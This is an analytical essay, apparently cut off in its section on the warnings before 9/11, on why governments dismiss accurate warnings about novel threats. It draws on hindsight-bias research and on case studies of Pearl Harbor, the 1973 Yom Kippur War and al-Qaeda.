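# Why governments dismiss accurate warnings about novel threats

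## What counts as dismissing an accurate warning

Governments maintain intelligence services, health agencies and financial regulators partly to warn them of dangers. Disasters still surprise them, and the inquiry that follows usually finds that a person or a whole office had predicted what happened. The Institute for National Security Studies in Israel (INSS, 2025) concludes that reliable warning intelligence was available before the classic surprise attacks of the twentieth century, including China's attack in the Korean War, but that its readers misinterpreted it and kept misjudging the threat until the attack had begun.

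Scholars of intelligence have long asked why people with the power to act so often fail to act on a correct warning. Part of the answer may be that there was less warning than there seems in hindsight. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, studied conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 with two colleagues. According to Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), writers on such cases tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to give a persuasive one. Deciding whether a government dismissed an accurate warning therefore requires some definitions and a close look at each case.

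### Terms

A *warning* is a statement to someone able to act that a specified harm is likely enough to need preparation or prevention. For example, American intelligence agencies told U.S. leaders for decades that North Korea was developing nuclear weapons.

A *novel threat* is a danger with no close precedent in the experience of the officials who must judge it. Novelty therefore depends as much on the officials as on the danger. European officials had planned for influenza, which Meyer thinks is one reason they underestimated the coronavirus in 2020, while many Asian governments had planned for deadlier viruses. Novel threats are also harder to forecast. Meyer (2016) points out in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that nobody has been able to test the relevant theories on earlier cases, and that the theories may not apply. Bar (2025) adds in *Intelligence and the Unknown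 Unknown* that intelligence services are not looking for some threats at all.

*Strategic warning* is notice of a broad danger, usually given early and without a time or place. *Tactical warning* is notice of a particular event, specific enough to guide immediate action. Norway's government received both. The strategic warning was that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying Norwegian companies, and lawmakers gave ministers broad powers to intervene. The tactical warning came when a Russian-connected buyer tried to acquire the engine maker Bergen Engines, and ministers used the new powers to stop the sale in March 2021.

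Practitioners disagree about where strategic warning ends and tactical warning begins. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), reserves "tactical" for warning of attacks already under way or too close to call off, and counts any warning early enough to permit countermeasures as strategic. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found so little agreement among American intelligence officers that it recommends phasing out both terms. The terms still have one use, which is to distinguish officials who knew that something was coming from those who knew what, where and when.

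*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a 2024 collection of case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, distinguishes two types of warning failure (Proctor, 2025). In a Type A failure, or *detection failure*, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or communicate it. In a Type B failure, or *response failure*, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it. Grønning and Stenslie give examples of both in an article for KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre in London. Before the 2015 Paris attacks, French agencies had extensive information pointing to a major attack but cooperated too poorly to put it together (Type A). At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, American leaders who mistrusted their intelligence services ignored reports that a deadly respiratory disease was spreading in China and beyond (Type B). The *warning-response gap* is the distance between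 receiving a credible warning and acting in proportion to it.

Grabo, a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense for thirty years, held that a warning is useless unless it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him. Henry Kissinger, as a recipient of warnings, reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." According to Proctor, most writers on the subject agree that a warning must convince, but Grønning and Stenslie think there are limits to how far an intelligence service is obliged to persuade its readers. Their caution seems right, at least as a matter of definition, because nobody could dismiss a warning if a message had to persuade in order to count as one.

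### Four kinds of dismissal

People say that a government "dismissed" a warning when any of four rather different things happened.

The warning may never have reached anyone who could act. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes how information in the American system passes through people in several roles before reaching a policymaker with authority, and any of them can misjudge it. By Grønning and Stenslie's definition, this is a Type A failure even if an analyst saw the danger, because the intelligence service did not communicate it.

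Officials may also receive a warning but not believe it. They learn to look for the interest behind a claim, and Meyer cites reporting that some in Washington discounted early coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias about China.

The recipient may instead have believed the warning but put other things first. Ministers receive warnings from every field, typically with a request for money, whereas an expert rarely sees warnings from outside a single field. Ministers tend to put other concerns ahead of mass atrocities in a country of no strategic importance, however well the risk is documented.

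A recipient may also believe the warning but judge the remedy too burdensome. Of the four cases, this is the hardest to call a dismissal. Grønning and Stenslie argue that a conscious and informed decision not to act is itself a sufficient response. By that standard, a government that weighs the danger against the burden of preventing it and decides not to act has responded to the warning, though perhaps wrongly. If nobody weighs the two, that looks much more like dismissal. In early 2020, for example, British officials considered lockdowns like those in China and Italy inconceivable for Britain and so did not examine them in depth, according to a Reuters investigation that Meyer cites.

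A government can take a warning seriously and still fail to prevent the harm, so the harm alone does not show that the warning was dismissed. The United States, for example, tried both inducements and coercion to stop North Korea's nuclear program, but North Korea still tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### Four questions for every case

1. What exactly did the warner predict, and when?
2. Who received the warning?
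3. What could the recipients have done about it?
4. How many similar warnings proved false?

The wording of the prediction matters because a vague enough statement will fit almost any disaster. Meyer's co-author Florian Otto re-examined the early warnings of the Rwandan genocide and found that many lacked specificity or credibility, or didn't meet the basic criteria for a warning, although writers on the genocide often describe them as plentiful and high-quality.

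Who receives a warning can matter as much as its content. Brett Crozier, captain of the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, lost his command for copying too many people on an outspoken message about the virus spreading on board. But a scientist who tells only a journal or a junior official has not yet warned anyone who can act.

Six months before an attack, a government has many options but poor evidence, and by the time the evidence is much better, a few hours before, most of those options have gone. Meyer therefore counts a case as a "failure" only if officials could have done better with the knowledge and means they had at the time. This is a stricter test than whether some action would, in hindsight, have been worth taking.

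Accounts of ignored warnings leave out the fourth question most often. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not happen and that nobody prevented, and false alarms can be expensive. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed the airspace of northern Europe under a rule that treated any concentration of ash as unsafe. Flights fell by more than 80 per cent within three days, and the industry lost over $1.7 billion before the authorities changed how they measured the ash and let flights resume.

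People also remember false alarms. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged that swine flu would spread widely but was slow to recognise that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. Critics said Britain was one of them, and people still remembered the criticism when the coronavirus arrived. It can be reasonable to doubt a new warning after a record like that. How reasonable this is depends partly on the *base rate*, meaning how often such events happen.

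### Hindsight

Anyone who asks these questions already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff devised the standard experiments. In *Hindsight bias*, a later reflection on that work, Fischhoff says he was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how critics blamed commanders for missing signals that were buried in noise.

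Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and true for only one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of the four outcomes had been. Students who were not told an outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Being told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent.

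Across four events and 547 students, Fischhoff could make 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The extra sentence also changed which facts looked important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while a group who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Something similar presumably happens with a memo that turned out to be right, which stands out from the others only after the event.

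Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, a shift not significantly smaller than before. In a third experiment, which comes closest to the task of a public inquiry, students guessed how other people who did not know the outcome had judged the same passage. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Memory is biased in the same direction. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 per cent of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, the bias was weak and not statistically significant.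 This bias can affect people who gave warnings as well as officials. Someone who sincerely recalls having foreseen an event may be wrong about how strongly they said so at the time, so a dated document is better evidence than a memoir.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but it shows up less reliably in any one experiment than its fame suggests. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, in fields as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Direct repeats of the original study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science database, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a medium-sized effect in 2021 with 890 participants, while Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 found none.

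The CIA (1999) told its analysts, in a chapter first printed in 1978, that knowing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability. In Fischhoff's data the odds doubled, which is a smaller change, because doubling the odds raises a probability of 25 per cent to 40, not 50. A shift of ten or fifteen points makes an event look less surprising but not certain, and it does little to excuse an official who had a specific warning in writing. However, Fischhoff's subjects were students reading about an obscure war, and the effect could be larger for investigators looking into a catastrophe the whole country has watched.

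Telling people about the bias does not remove it. The CIA chapter describes subjects who learned of it beforehand and tried to compensate, but failed. The chapter suggests that investigators imagine the opposite had happened and ask whether that would also have seemed predictable from the same information. If so, the evidence at the time supported either outcome.

### Warnings that prevent their own event

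When officials believe a warning and act on it, and the harm never comes, the outcome looks the same from outside as a false alarm. "A non-event attracts no attention", as Grabo puts it, and one can rarely prove that the forecast averted anything. According to Grønning and Stenslie, people then tend to conclude that the intelligence service cried wolf and that the government wasted money on countermeasures. They add that the service tends to grow more timid and its readers tend to trust it less the next time.

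Successful warnings are harder to tell from false alarms for some dangers than for others. In 2006 British authorities broke up an al-Qaeda plot to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, and Grønning and Stenslie can call that an unequivocal success because there was an identifiable plot to disrupt. When a bank run or an epidemic never starts, there is no comparable evidence that a warning prevented it. Any count of false alarms about such dangers will therefore include some successes, and nobody can say how many.

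### The warnings nobody collects

Crossing the truth of a warning with its reception gives four possibilities.

| | Officials acted | Officials dismissed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The threat was as serious as the warner said | Airliner plot, 2006 | COVID-19 in the United States, early 2020 |
| The threat was absent or much milder | Swine flu, 2009 | Hardly any record |

Books about ignored warnings draw almost entirely on the top right-hand cell, partly because failures of that kind become public and lead to hearings, reports and declassified papers, whereas successes often stay secret. Parliaments don't hold inquiries into disasters that did not occur, so the bottom right-hand cell has very few recorded cases, though it may well have the most actual cases of the four.

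A collection of only true warnings that officials ignored cannot show what distinguishes true warnings from false ones. Suppose everyone who gave a warning in the collection was a stubborn specialist with good data and few allies in the ministry. That would be useful to know only alongside the number of such specialists who were wrong, and the collection leaves them out. Explanations that focus on the officials have the same problem. If officials were busy and overconfident before every disaster, they may have been just as busy and overconfident in years when nothing happened.

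Meyer's 2016 article shows how much difference it can make to study over-reactions as well as under-reactions. Meyer compared three under-reactions (the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and Russia's moves against Ukraine in 2013 and 2014) with three over-reactions (the invasion of Iraq, swine flu and the volcanic ash). In all six, decision-makers had misapplied the lessons of an earlier episode. Someone who studied only the under-reactions would naturally have cited this as a reason why governments ignore warnings, although it was just as common among the over-reactions. Six cases is a small number, and Meyer calls the results preliminary. All six were also fiascos prominent in the news, so they cannot show how often officials misapply old lessons without a fiasco following.

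## Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and the theory of surprise attack

Most theories about why governments ignore warnings began with two surprise attacks. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, and 2,403 Americans died. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights. Both the United States and Israel had a great deal of information beforehand. Investigators have since examined it almost item by item, so researchers can consider what each item could have meant to the officer who read it at the time.

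Both dangers had precedents, but the form of each attack was unfamiliar. British carrier aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940, and Egypt and Israel had exchanged fire across the Suez Canal until 1970. In 1941, however, Japan's carriers crossed thousands of miles of ocean to attack, and in 1973 Egypt's army launched a ground offensive with no hope of controlling the air.

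### What American officers knew in 1941

The people responsible for defending Pearl Harbor were familiar with the idea of an air raid on it. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy wrote in a letter that war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack there, and ranked air bombing as the greatest danger. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* printed the letter from the first official inquiry. In February Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, called a surprise attack a possibility. In March two air commanders in Hawaii estimated that a raid might come without any warning from American intelligence. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, reports Kimmel's statement and the air commanders' estimate in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), its digest of the congressional investigation.

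Strategic warning therefore existed. The harder question is what the later, more specific information meant.

American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, a source they called Magic. In the autumn of 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, and on 15 November it asked the consulate to report at least twice a week and take extra care over secrecy. With hindsight this looks like preparation for bombing. The historian Tom Johnson writes in *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* that American officers presumed the requests had to do with sabotage. They could also have been routine spying, since the Japanese were investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila too. No senior officer in Washington attached much importance to the messages, and nobody sent them to Kimmel. After the war, Japanese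 officers listed the information that the attacking force had used, and the list did not include the consulate's reports on ship locations.

The Japanese carriers presented a different problem because the evidence was a lack of radio signals. In November American radio analysts lost track of them. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six, and the next day Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, had no reliable information on four carriers. Ships might be silent because they were at sea under orders not to transmit, or because they were in port. Layton assumed that the carriers were in home waters. Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief of war plans in Washington, testified after the attack that the sudden drop in radio traffic had convinced his staff that the Japanese fleet had put to sea, though hindsight may have coloured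 his account.

In the first days of December, Japanese diplomats in Washington, London and elsewhere began destroying their codes. Nearly every witness later agreed that this meant war, but it did not show where the war would start. Kimmel did not think the news vital and did not tell General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii. Short testified that it would have affected him more than anything else, although an officer on his staff had heard of it from other sources and may have passed it on.

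On 27 November, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, sent Kimmel a "war warning" to expect an aggressive move within days. Stark named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya and possibly Borneo as targets, but did not mention Hawaii. The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*, part of a later navy investigation, collects testimony about what the sender and the recipient each had in mind. Stark left Hawaii out because the best evidence pointed elsewhere. Turner, who drafted the message, testified that he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii but had listed only places where Japan might land troops.

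Stark also ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment". Turner took this to mean that carriers would put to sea and scouting would begin, and Stark expected long-range air patrols. In Hawaii, Admiral Claude Bloch could not recall having seen the phrase before. Charles McMorris of Kimmel's staff thought the fleet had complied, mainly by sending aircraft to Midway and Wake. Stark did not ask Kimmel to report what he had done, and Kimmel did not ask what Stark wanted. Short, who had a separate warning from the army, prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them.

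The last signal came at 7:02 on the morning of the attack, when two privates at an army radar station on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. Kermit Tyler, the army lieutenant on duty, told them to disregard it because a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from the mainland. Those bombers arrived in the middle of the attack. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Tyler did not try to confirm by radio that the aircraft were friendly. Less than an hour remained before the attack, which was enough time to man guns and launch some fighters but not to get the fleet out of harbour.

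Meanwhile each commander was relying on the other. Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the army had its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

### Too much noise or too few signals?

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the field the terms it still uses. She called information that points to the coming event a *signal*, and the irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading information around it *noise*. She argued that the American government had plenty of signals in 1941, but that they were scattered among several agencies and that many other signs pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Those who expected a move south could find good evidence for it, and much of that evidence was correct, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor.

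The signals could be told apart from the noise only once the outcome was known. In a later paper, excerpted by SKMurphy (2018), Wohlstetter observed that the noise was the first thing forgotten in most accounts of Pearl Harbor, which made the signals look far clearer than they had been. According to CIA's *Review Pearl Harbor*, she also examined how alerts in June, July and October 1941 affected reactions in December. She concluded that no source of intelligence will ever give certainty, and that defence plans have to work without it.

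The way Washington handled Magic made the noise worse. Johnson describes how couriers carried the decoded messages around the city and took them away after a few minutes. Readers had no files, so they had to judge new messages on the spot and remember the earlier ones. The congressional committee thought officials had come to value keeping the broken codes secret more than the information they gained from them.

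The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, saw the main danger as "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. A possibility that planners have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it.

The record of 1941 only partly bears this out, because Kimmel and others had considered an air raid and written about it. But that autumn, the analysts who followed the Japanese navy still assumed that it would fight a defensive war with its main fleet near home, as it had planned to do for two decades. This assumption had been correct until a few months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto proposed the attack in January 1941, and the Japanese naval staff resisted for nearly nine months before giving way. According to the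 U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009), American naval intelligence never detected the change and kept interpreting radio traffic in terms of the old strategy.

*Pearl Harbor*, an article by A. R. Northridge for CIA officers, blames a national stereotype instead. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy foreign weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying. Northridge also describes a university professor who, relying only on newspapers, announced on 5 December 1941 that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii as a diversion. The same weekend, speakers at a conference in a Midwestern city agreed that the United States had little or no chance of being drawn into a Pacific war. The professor's forecast was remarkably good, but nobody knows how many other professors had wrongly predicted war for an earlier weekend.

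Ariel Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, rejected the premise that the Americans had enough good information in 1941. He argued that they had too few reliable signals and that noise mattered much less.

The best evidence for Levite comes from Japanese naval messages that nobody could read in time. American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages from September to early December 1941, according to Frederick Parker's volume in the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*. Most of the navy's codebreaking officers were in Washington, where diplomatic traffic took up much of their effort, and they did not read the naval messages until 1945 and 1946. The naval messages showed carrier crews practising torpedo attacks on anchored warships, and tankers and carriers preparing to refuel at sea, which implied a distant naval target. Wohlstetter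 could not have used these messages because she worked from open sources, as NSA's *Book Review Pearl Harbor* notes.

Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then American codebreakers had made progress with the main Japanese naval code. In *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020), Laurance Safford, who had run the navy's codebreaking section, rated the code more than 80 per cent readable in April and May 1942, which is probably generous. In May the codebreakers in Hawaii learned that Japan would attack a place it called AF, which they believed was Midway. At their suggestion, the base on Midway broadcast a false report that it was short of water, and the Japanese soon told their own forces that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, sent three carriers to wait nearby, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

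Midway and Pearl Harbor are not fully comparable. By June 1942 the United States was at war, so Nimitz needed no persuading that Japan would attack somewhere, and he could move his carriers without fear of provoking anyone. In November 1941 Washington was still anxious not to provoke Japan. The unread messages are also easy to overrate, because the 72 that Parker reprints were selected with knowledge of the outcome. An analyst in 1941 would have had to find them among 26,509 others, and then infer the target from references to torpedo drills and fuel drums.

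Levite still seems closer to the truth about the target. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, the naval intelligence available at the time did not indicate an attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter's account fits the broader question of whether war was coming. There were plenty of signals that it was, and most officers had read them correctly. That might have been enough to justify an alert. The congressional committee thought that Kimmel and Short could have gone on alert with the information they already had, though it also doubted that anyone could know what they would have done with more.

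A lack of signals cannot explain the American losses in the Philippines. The war warning named the islands, and commanders there knew about Pearl Harbor about nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached Clark Field. The attack still caught American bombers on the ground and destroyed about half of the heavy bomber force. Admiral Thomas Hart commanded the fleet based at Manila and had received the same warnings. He had already moved most of his surface ships south, and he lost one gunboat and two patrol aircraft on the first day.

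### Israel's assumption in 1973

Israel in 1973 had far better information about its enemy than Kimmel had. Its soldiers could watch Egyptian troops across the Suez Canal. Israeli planners assumed they would see Egyptian preparations at least 48 hours before a war, which would give them time to call up the reservists who made up most of the army.

Israel's military intelligence directorate judged those preparations by a set of beliefs known as "the Concept". According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. Syria would not fight without Egypt. These beliefs were reasonable, because Israel had destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and reports from a well-placed Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, showed that President Anwar Sadat regarded such weapons as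 a precondition for war.

In late 1972 Sadat decided instead to send infantry across the canal, hold a strip of the far bank and rely on ground-based missiles to keep Israeli aircraft away. This plan did not require the long-range bombers. The directorate's chief, Major General Eli Zeira, kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign and thought Egypt's air force would not be ready before the winter.

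Israeli analysts could reconcile the Concept with a great deal of contrary evidence because it made the aircraft a precondition for war. They reasoned that if Egypt lacked the aircraft, it could not be planning a war, so its troops near the canal had to be there for another reason. Exercises were a plausible one, because Egypt had held them there every year since the late 1960s and the analysts had learned to expect a surge of troops each time. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists, apparently for the exercise, and on 4 October it publicly released 20,000 of them.

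That night and the next day the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The evacuation was hard to explain as part of an exercise. Israeli analysts wondered whether Moscow had quarrelled with its allies or was afraid that Israel was about to strike first. On 5 October the directorate issued a report that described the Egyptian preparations in detail and still rated the probability of war as low.

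Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, was one of those who disagreed. In reports written on 1 and 3 October, he argued that the exercise was camouflage for an attack across the canal. The command's chief intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, left this argument out of the reports to headquarters, and Zeira learned of it only after the war. This was a detection failure, but it probably did Israel little harm, because Zeira had already heard similar arguments from more senior people and rejected them.

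The false alarm of the previous spring probably did more damage. In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in the middle of May. Zeira thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the reports seriously and put the army on a heightened alert, called Blue-White, until August. The army sped up the creation of new units and readied equipment near the front. Published estimates of the cost start at about $10 million. Egypt didn't attack, so Zeira appeared to have been right and Elazar to have wasted the money.

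According to a personal communication from the strategist Michael Handel, cited in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), Elazar complained that after May he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but failed to persuade his colleagues. The Israeli command had put the chance of attack higher in May than in October. Section 4 covers attempts to measure this "cry wolf" effect.

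Early on 6 October, Israel received Marwan's warning that war would begin that day. It started calling up its reserves that morning, and the attack came at about two in the afternoon.

Like American analysts in 1941, Israeli analysts in 1973 relied on an assumption that had been correct until the enemy secretly changed its strategy. But the 1973 case is much harder to explain with Levite's shortage theory, because Israel's signals were abundant and mostly accurate. Its defenders can point out that Israel lacked a precise and trusted report until the last morning, but the theory explains very little if a signal counts as good only when its reader believes it.

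### Why every remedy has a cost

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, concluded in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence supports more than one conclusion. Analysts who recognise this hedge their judgments, and leaders can then choose whichever part of a report suits them. Reforms made after one disaster weaken as the years pass without another. Betts thought that the psychology of leaders caused most major failures, and that leaders often dismissed correct estimates.

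Better organisation could not solve this, because each remedy creates a new problem. Analysts who always assume the worst raise expensive alarms and may provoke the enemy they fear. When rival experts argue in front of a leader, the debate strengthens the wrong arguments as well as the right ones, and a non-expert leader has trouble choosing between them. People soon learn to discount a devil's advocate who objects because it is the job. Israel took on this difficulty when it founded a devil's advocate unit after 1973.

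The inquiries into Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War disagreed about centralising intelligence, with each recommending more or less what the other had blamed for the failure. After Pearl Harbor, the congressional committee wanted army and navy intelligence completely integrated so that information would no longer get lost between them. In Israel in 1973, a single military directorate dominated the assessment of Egypt, and the Agranat Commission, which investigated the war, recommended more room for diverse and dissenting views.

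Betts also found opposite errors in how leaders use evidence. Before the Yom Kippur War, officials disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American policymakers gave too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to the analysis. Telling officials to trust either kind of evidence more would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other.

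Betts's strongest evidence is a footnote about the reforms that scholars proposed for Israel after 1973, such as a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and more independence for civilian agencies. For each reform, he lists an equivalent that the United States already had when it too failed to predict the war.

The theory predicts that surprises will continue however governments reorganise, and that investigators will always find accurate signals afterwards. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, treats these two propositions as a paradox that still drives much of the field. Midway counts against any strong version of the claim that surprise is inevitable, since better codebreaking and a receptive admiral prevented one there. It does not refute Betts, who allowed for modest improvement, but it does show a weakness in the theory, which doesn't specify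 how often failures will occur. One failure in ten years and one in fifty would both fit, and the difference matters to a government deciding how much to spend on warning.

Handel, who had studied the 1973 war closely, described the difficulty as a set of paradoxes in articles from 1977 and 1984. One is that the more reckless an attack appears, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less reckless. Both Yamamoto and Sadat benefited from this. Another is that the longer an intelligence agency has been right, the less anyone questions it, so its eventual mistake does more damage. This fits Zeira's position in October 1973 almost exactly.

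Handel also argued that a more sensitive warning system catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, and that frequent alarms make people stop listening. Betts repeats a story, which may be apocryphal, about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who rejected his colleagues' predictions of war every year and was "only wrong twice". His forecasts would have been right in almost every year but missed both world wars.

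Another of Handel's paradoxes is that a correct warning can prevent the attack it predicts and so appear false. The Blue-White alert may be an example. Sadat later claimed that he had not intended to attack in May 1973, but other accounts hold that Egypt postponed a real plan. Historians therefore cannot be sure that the alert, the most famous false alarm in this literature, was false.

Together, the paradoxes predict that collecting more intelligence will cause more confusion and that repeated alerts will dull the response. Midway does not fit the first prediction well, because the Japanese plan became clearer as the codebreakers read more messages. The paradoxes are also hard to test as a group, because almost any failure will fit one of them. They can explain a failure by either distrust of an agency with a poor record or excessive trust in one with a good record.

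### Were particular people to blame?

The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph thought that explanations of this kind put too little blame on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), and in an earlier article with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, he argued that the surprise of 1973 depended heavily on Zeira and on Yona Bandman, the head of the directorate's Egyptian desk. In his account, both men had a strong "need for cognitive closure", a psychological term for wanting a firm answer and disliking ambiguity. They discouraged dissent and presented their own opinion as settled.

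Bar-Joseph's most serious charge is that Zeira let Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believe that secret listening devices Israel had planted in Egypt were working and had picked up nothing alarming. In the days before the war, Zeira had refused requests from subordinates to activate the devices. If Bar-Joseph is right, the lack of alarming intercepts that reassured Elazar and Dayan was not evidence of Egypt's intentions, because the devices had not been activated. Zeira has disputed accounts of this kind.

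This theory predicts that different people with the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion, as Siman-Tov did in 1973. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was also more worried than Zeira, and flew to London to meet Marwan on the night before the attack.

Pearl Harbor is evidence against closed-mindedness as a general explanation. Officers in several departments, in Washington and in Hawaii, independently misjudged the same danger, and they are unlikely to have all shared an unusual personality. Zeira also had the same temperament in May 1973, when his confident forecast of no war came true, as he had in October. Closed-mindedness may explain why he failed to change his mind, but it doesn't explain why he was wrong. Bar-Joseph's evidence that Zeira misled his superiors about the listening devices is stronger than the psychological explanation,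 because misleading them was a fault whether or not war followed.

### Warning and response

Alexander George, a Stanford political scientist, and Jane Holl, then executive director of the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, shifted attention from warnings to what leaders do with them. Their 1997 paper for the commission, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, argued that earlier and better warnings will not by themselves produce a better response. Taking a warning seriously may force a leader to make a costly or politically dangerous decision, which gives the leader a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. This is easiest when the warning is early and the evidence is still thin.

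George and Holl thought an uncertain warning could still justify collecting more information, reviewing commitments and rehearsing the decisions that would follow if it proved correct. Wohlstetter's later paper had similarly recommended preparing a wider range of responses so that officials could match their action to ambiguous information. Betts also came to place more of the blame on the users of intelligence. The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that failures occur more often "at the consuming than the producing end".

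If response is the harder problem, we would expect leaders to hesitate even after they accept a warning, and for longest when acting has serious drawbacks. The loss of the bombers in the Philippines fits this fairly well. The morning of 6 October 1973 also fits, up to a point. Israel's leaders already believed that war was hours away, but Elazar wanted to mobilise far more of the reserves than Dayan did, and their disagreement took up part of the morning before the prime minister, Golda Meir, sided with Elazar. Meir rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first from the air because she feared losing American support. By Grønning and Stenslie's standard, her refusal was a response because it was an informed decision.

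The rest of the 1973 record fits less well. Israel's leaders lost a few hours that morning to disagreement, but they had already lost most of the preceding week because their intelligence service told them that war was unlikely. Once they had a report they trusted, they began mobilising the same day. Cost had not stopped Israel in the spring, when Elazar spent heavily in response to a warning that his own intelligence chief doubted. George and Holl were writing mainly about preventive diplomacy, where a government may have months to act and little at stake at home. A country that expects an invasion has stronger reasons to respond, and in October 1973 Israel was slow to do so mainly because its leaders did not believe the warning.

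## Warnings about al-Qaeda before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, outside Washington. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed 2,977 people. Al-Qaeda was a jihadist organisation that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered him.

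American officials in 2001 expected an attack, whereas Israel's leaders in October 1973 had mostly not believed that war was coming. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both thought bin Laden dangerous, and by the summer of 2001 many intelligence officials were sure that he was planning something terrible. They did not know where, when or how, and they did far more to protect Americans abroad than at home.

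### Warnings from 1993 to 2000

In February 1993 a truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people, and prosecutors soon put several of the bombers in prison. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the later attacks, thought this success did some harm because the trials did not bring bin Laden's network to policymakers' attention and obscured the need to find out how large the new threat was.

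In July 1995 the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) calls the estimate an excellent summary of what was then known.

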